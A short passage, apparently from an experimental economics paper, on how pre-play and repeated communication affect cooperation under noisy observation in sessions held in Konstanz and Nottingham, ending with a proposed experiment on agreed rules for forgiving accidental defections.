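In Konstanz, one conversation resolved players' doubts about whether their partner meant to cooperate at the start, regardless of what they could observe afterwards. It could not resolve doubts about what the partner did in later rounds. When actions are observed with error, each bad signal renews those doubts, and further communication can resolve them only if the partner's account is credible, which it rarely was in Nottingham.

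Before the first round, players could also settle a third doubt, about how the partner will respond to an accident. For example, they could agree to overlook one bad signal and retaliate after two. This would let them keep cooperating after most accidents without talking again, but hardly any pairs in Konstanz thought to make such an agreement. An experiment that prompted pairs to make one could show how much repeated talk helps because pairs lack a plan for accidents, and how much it helps because players hear again that their partner means well.
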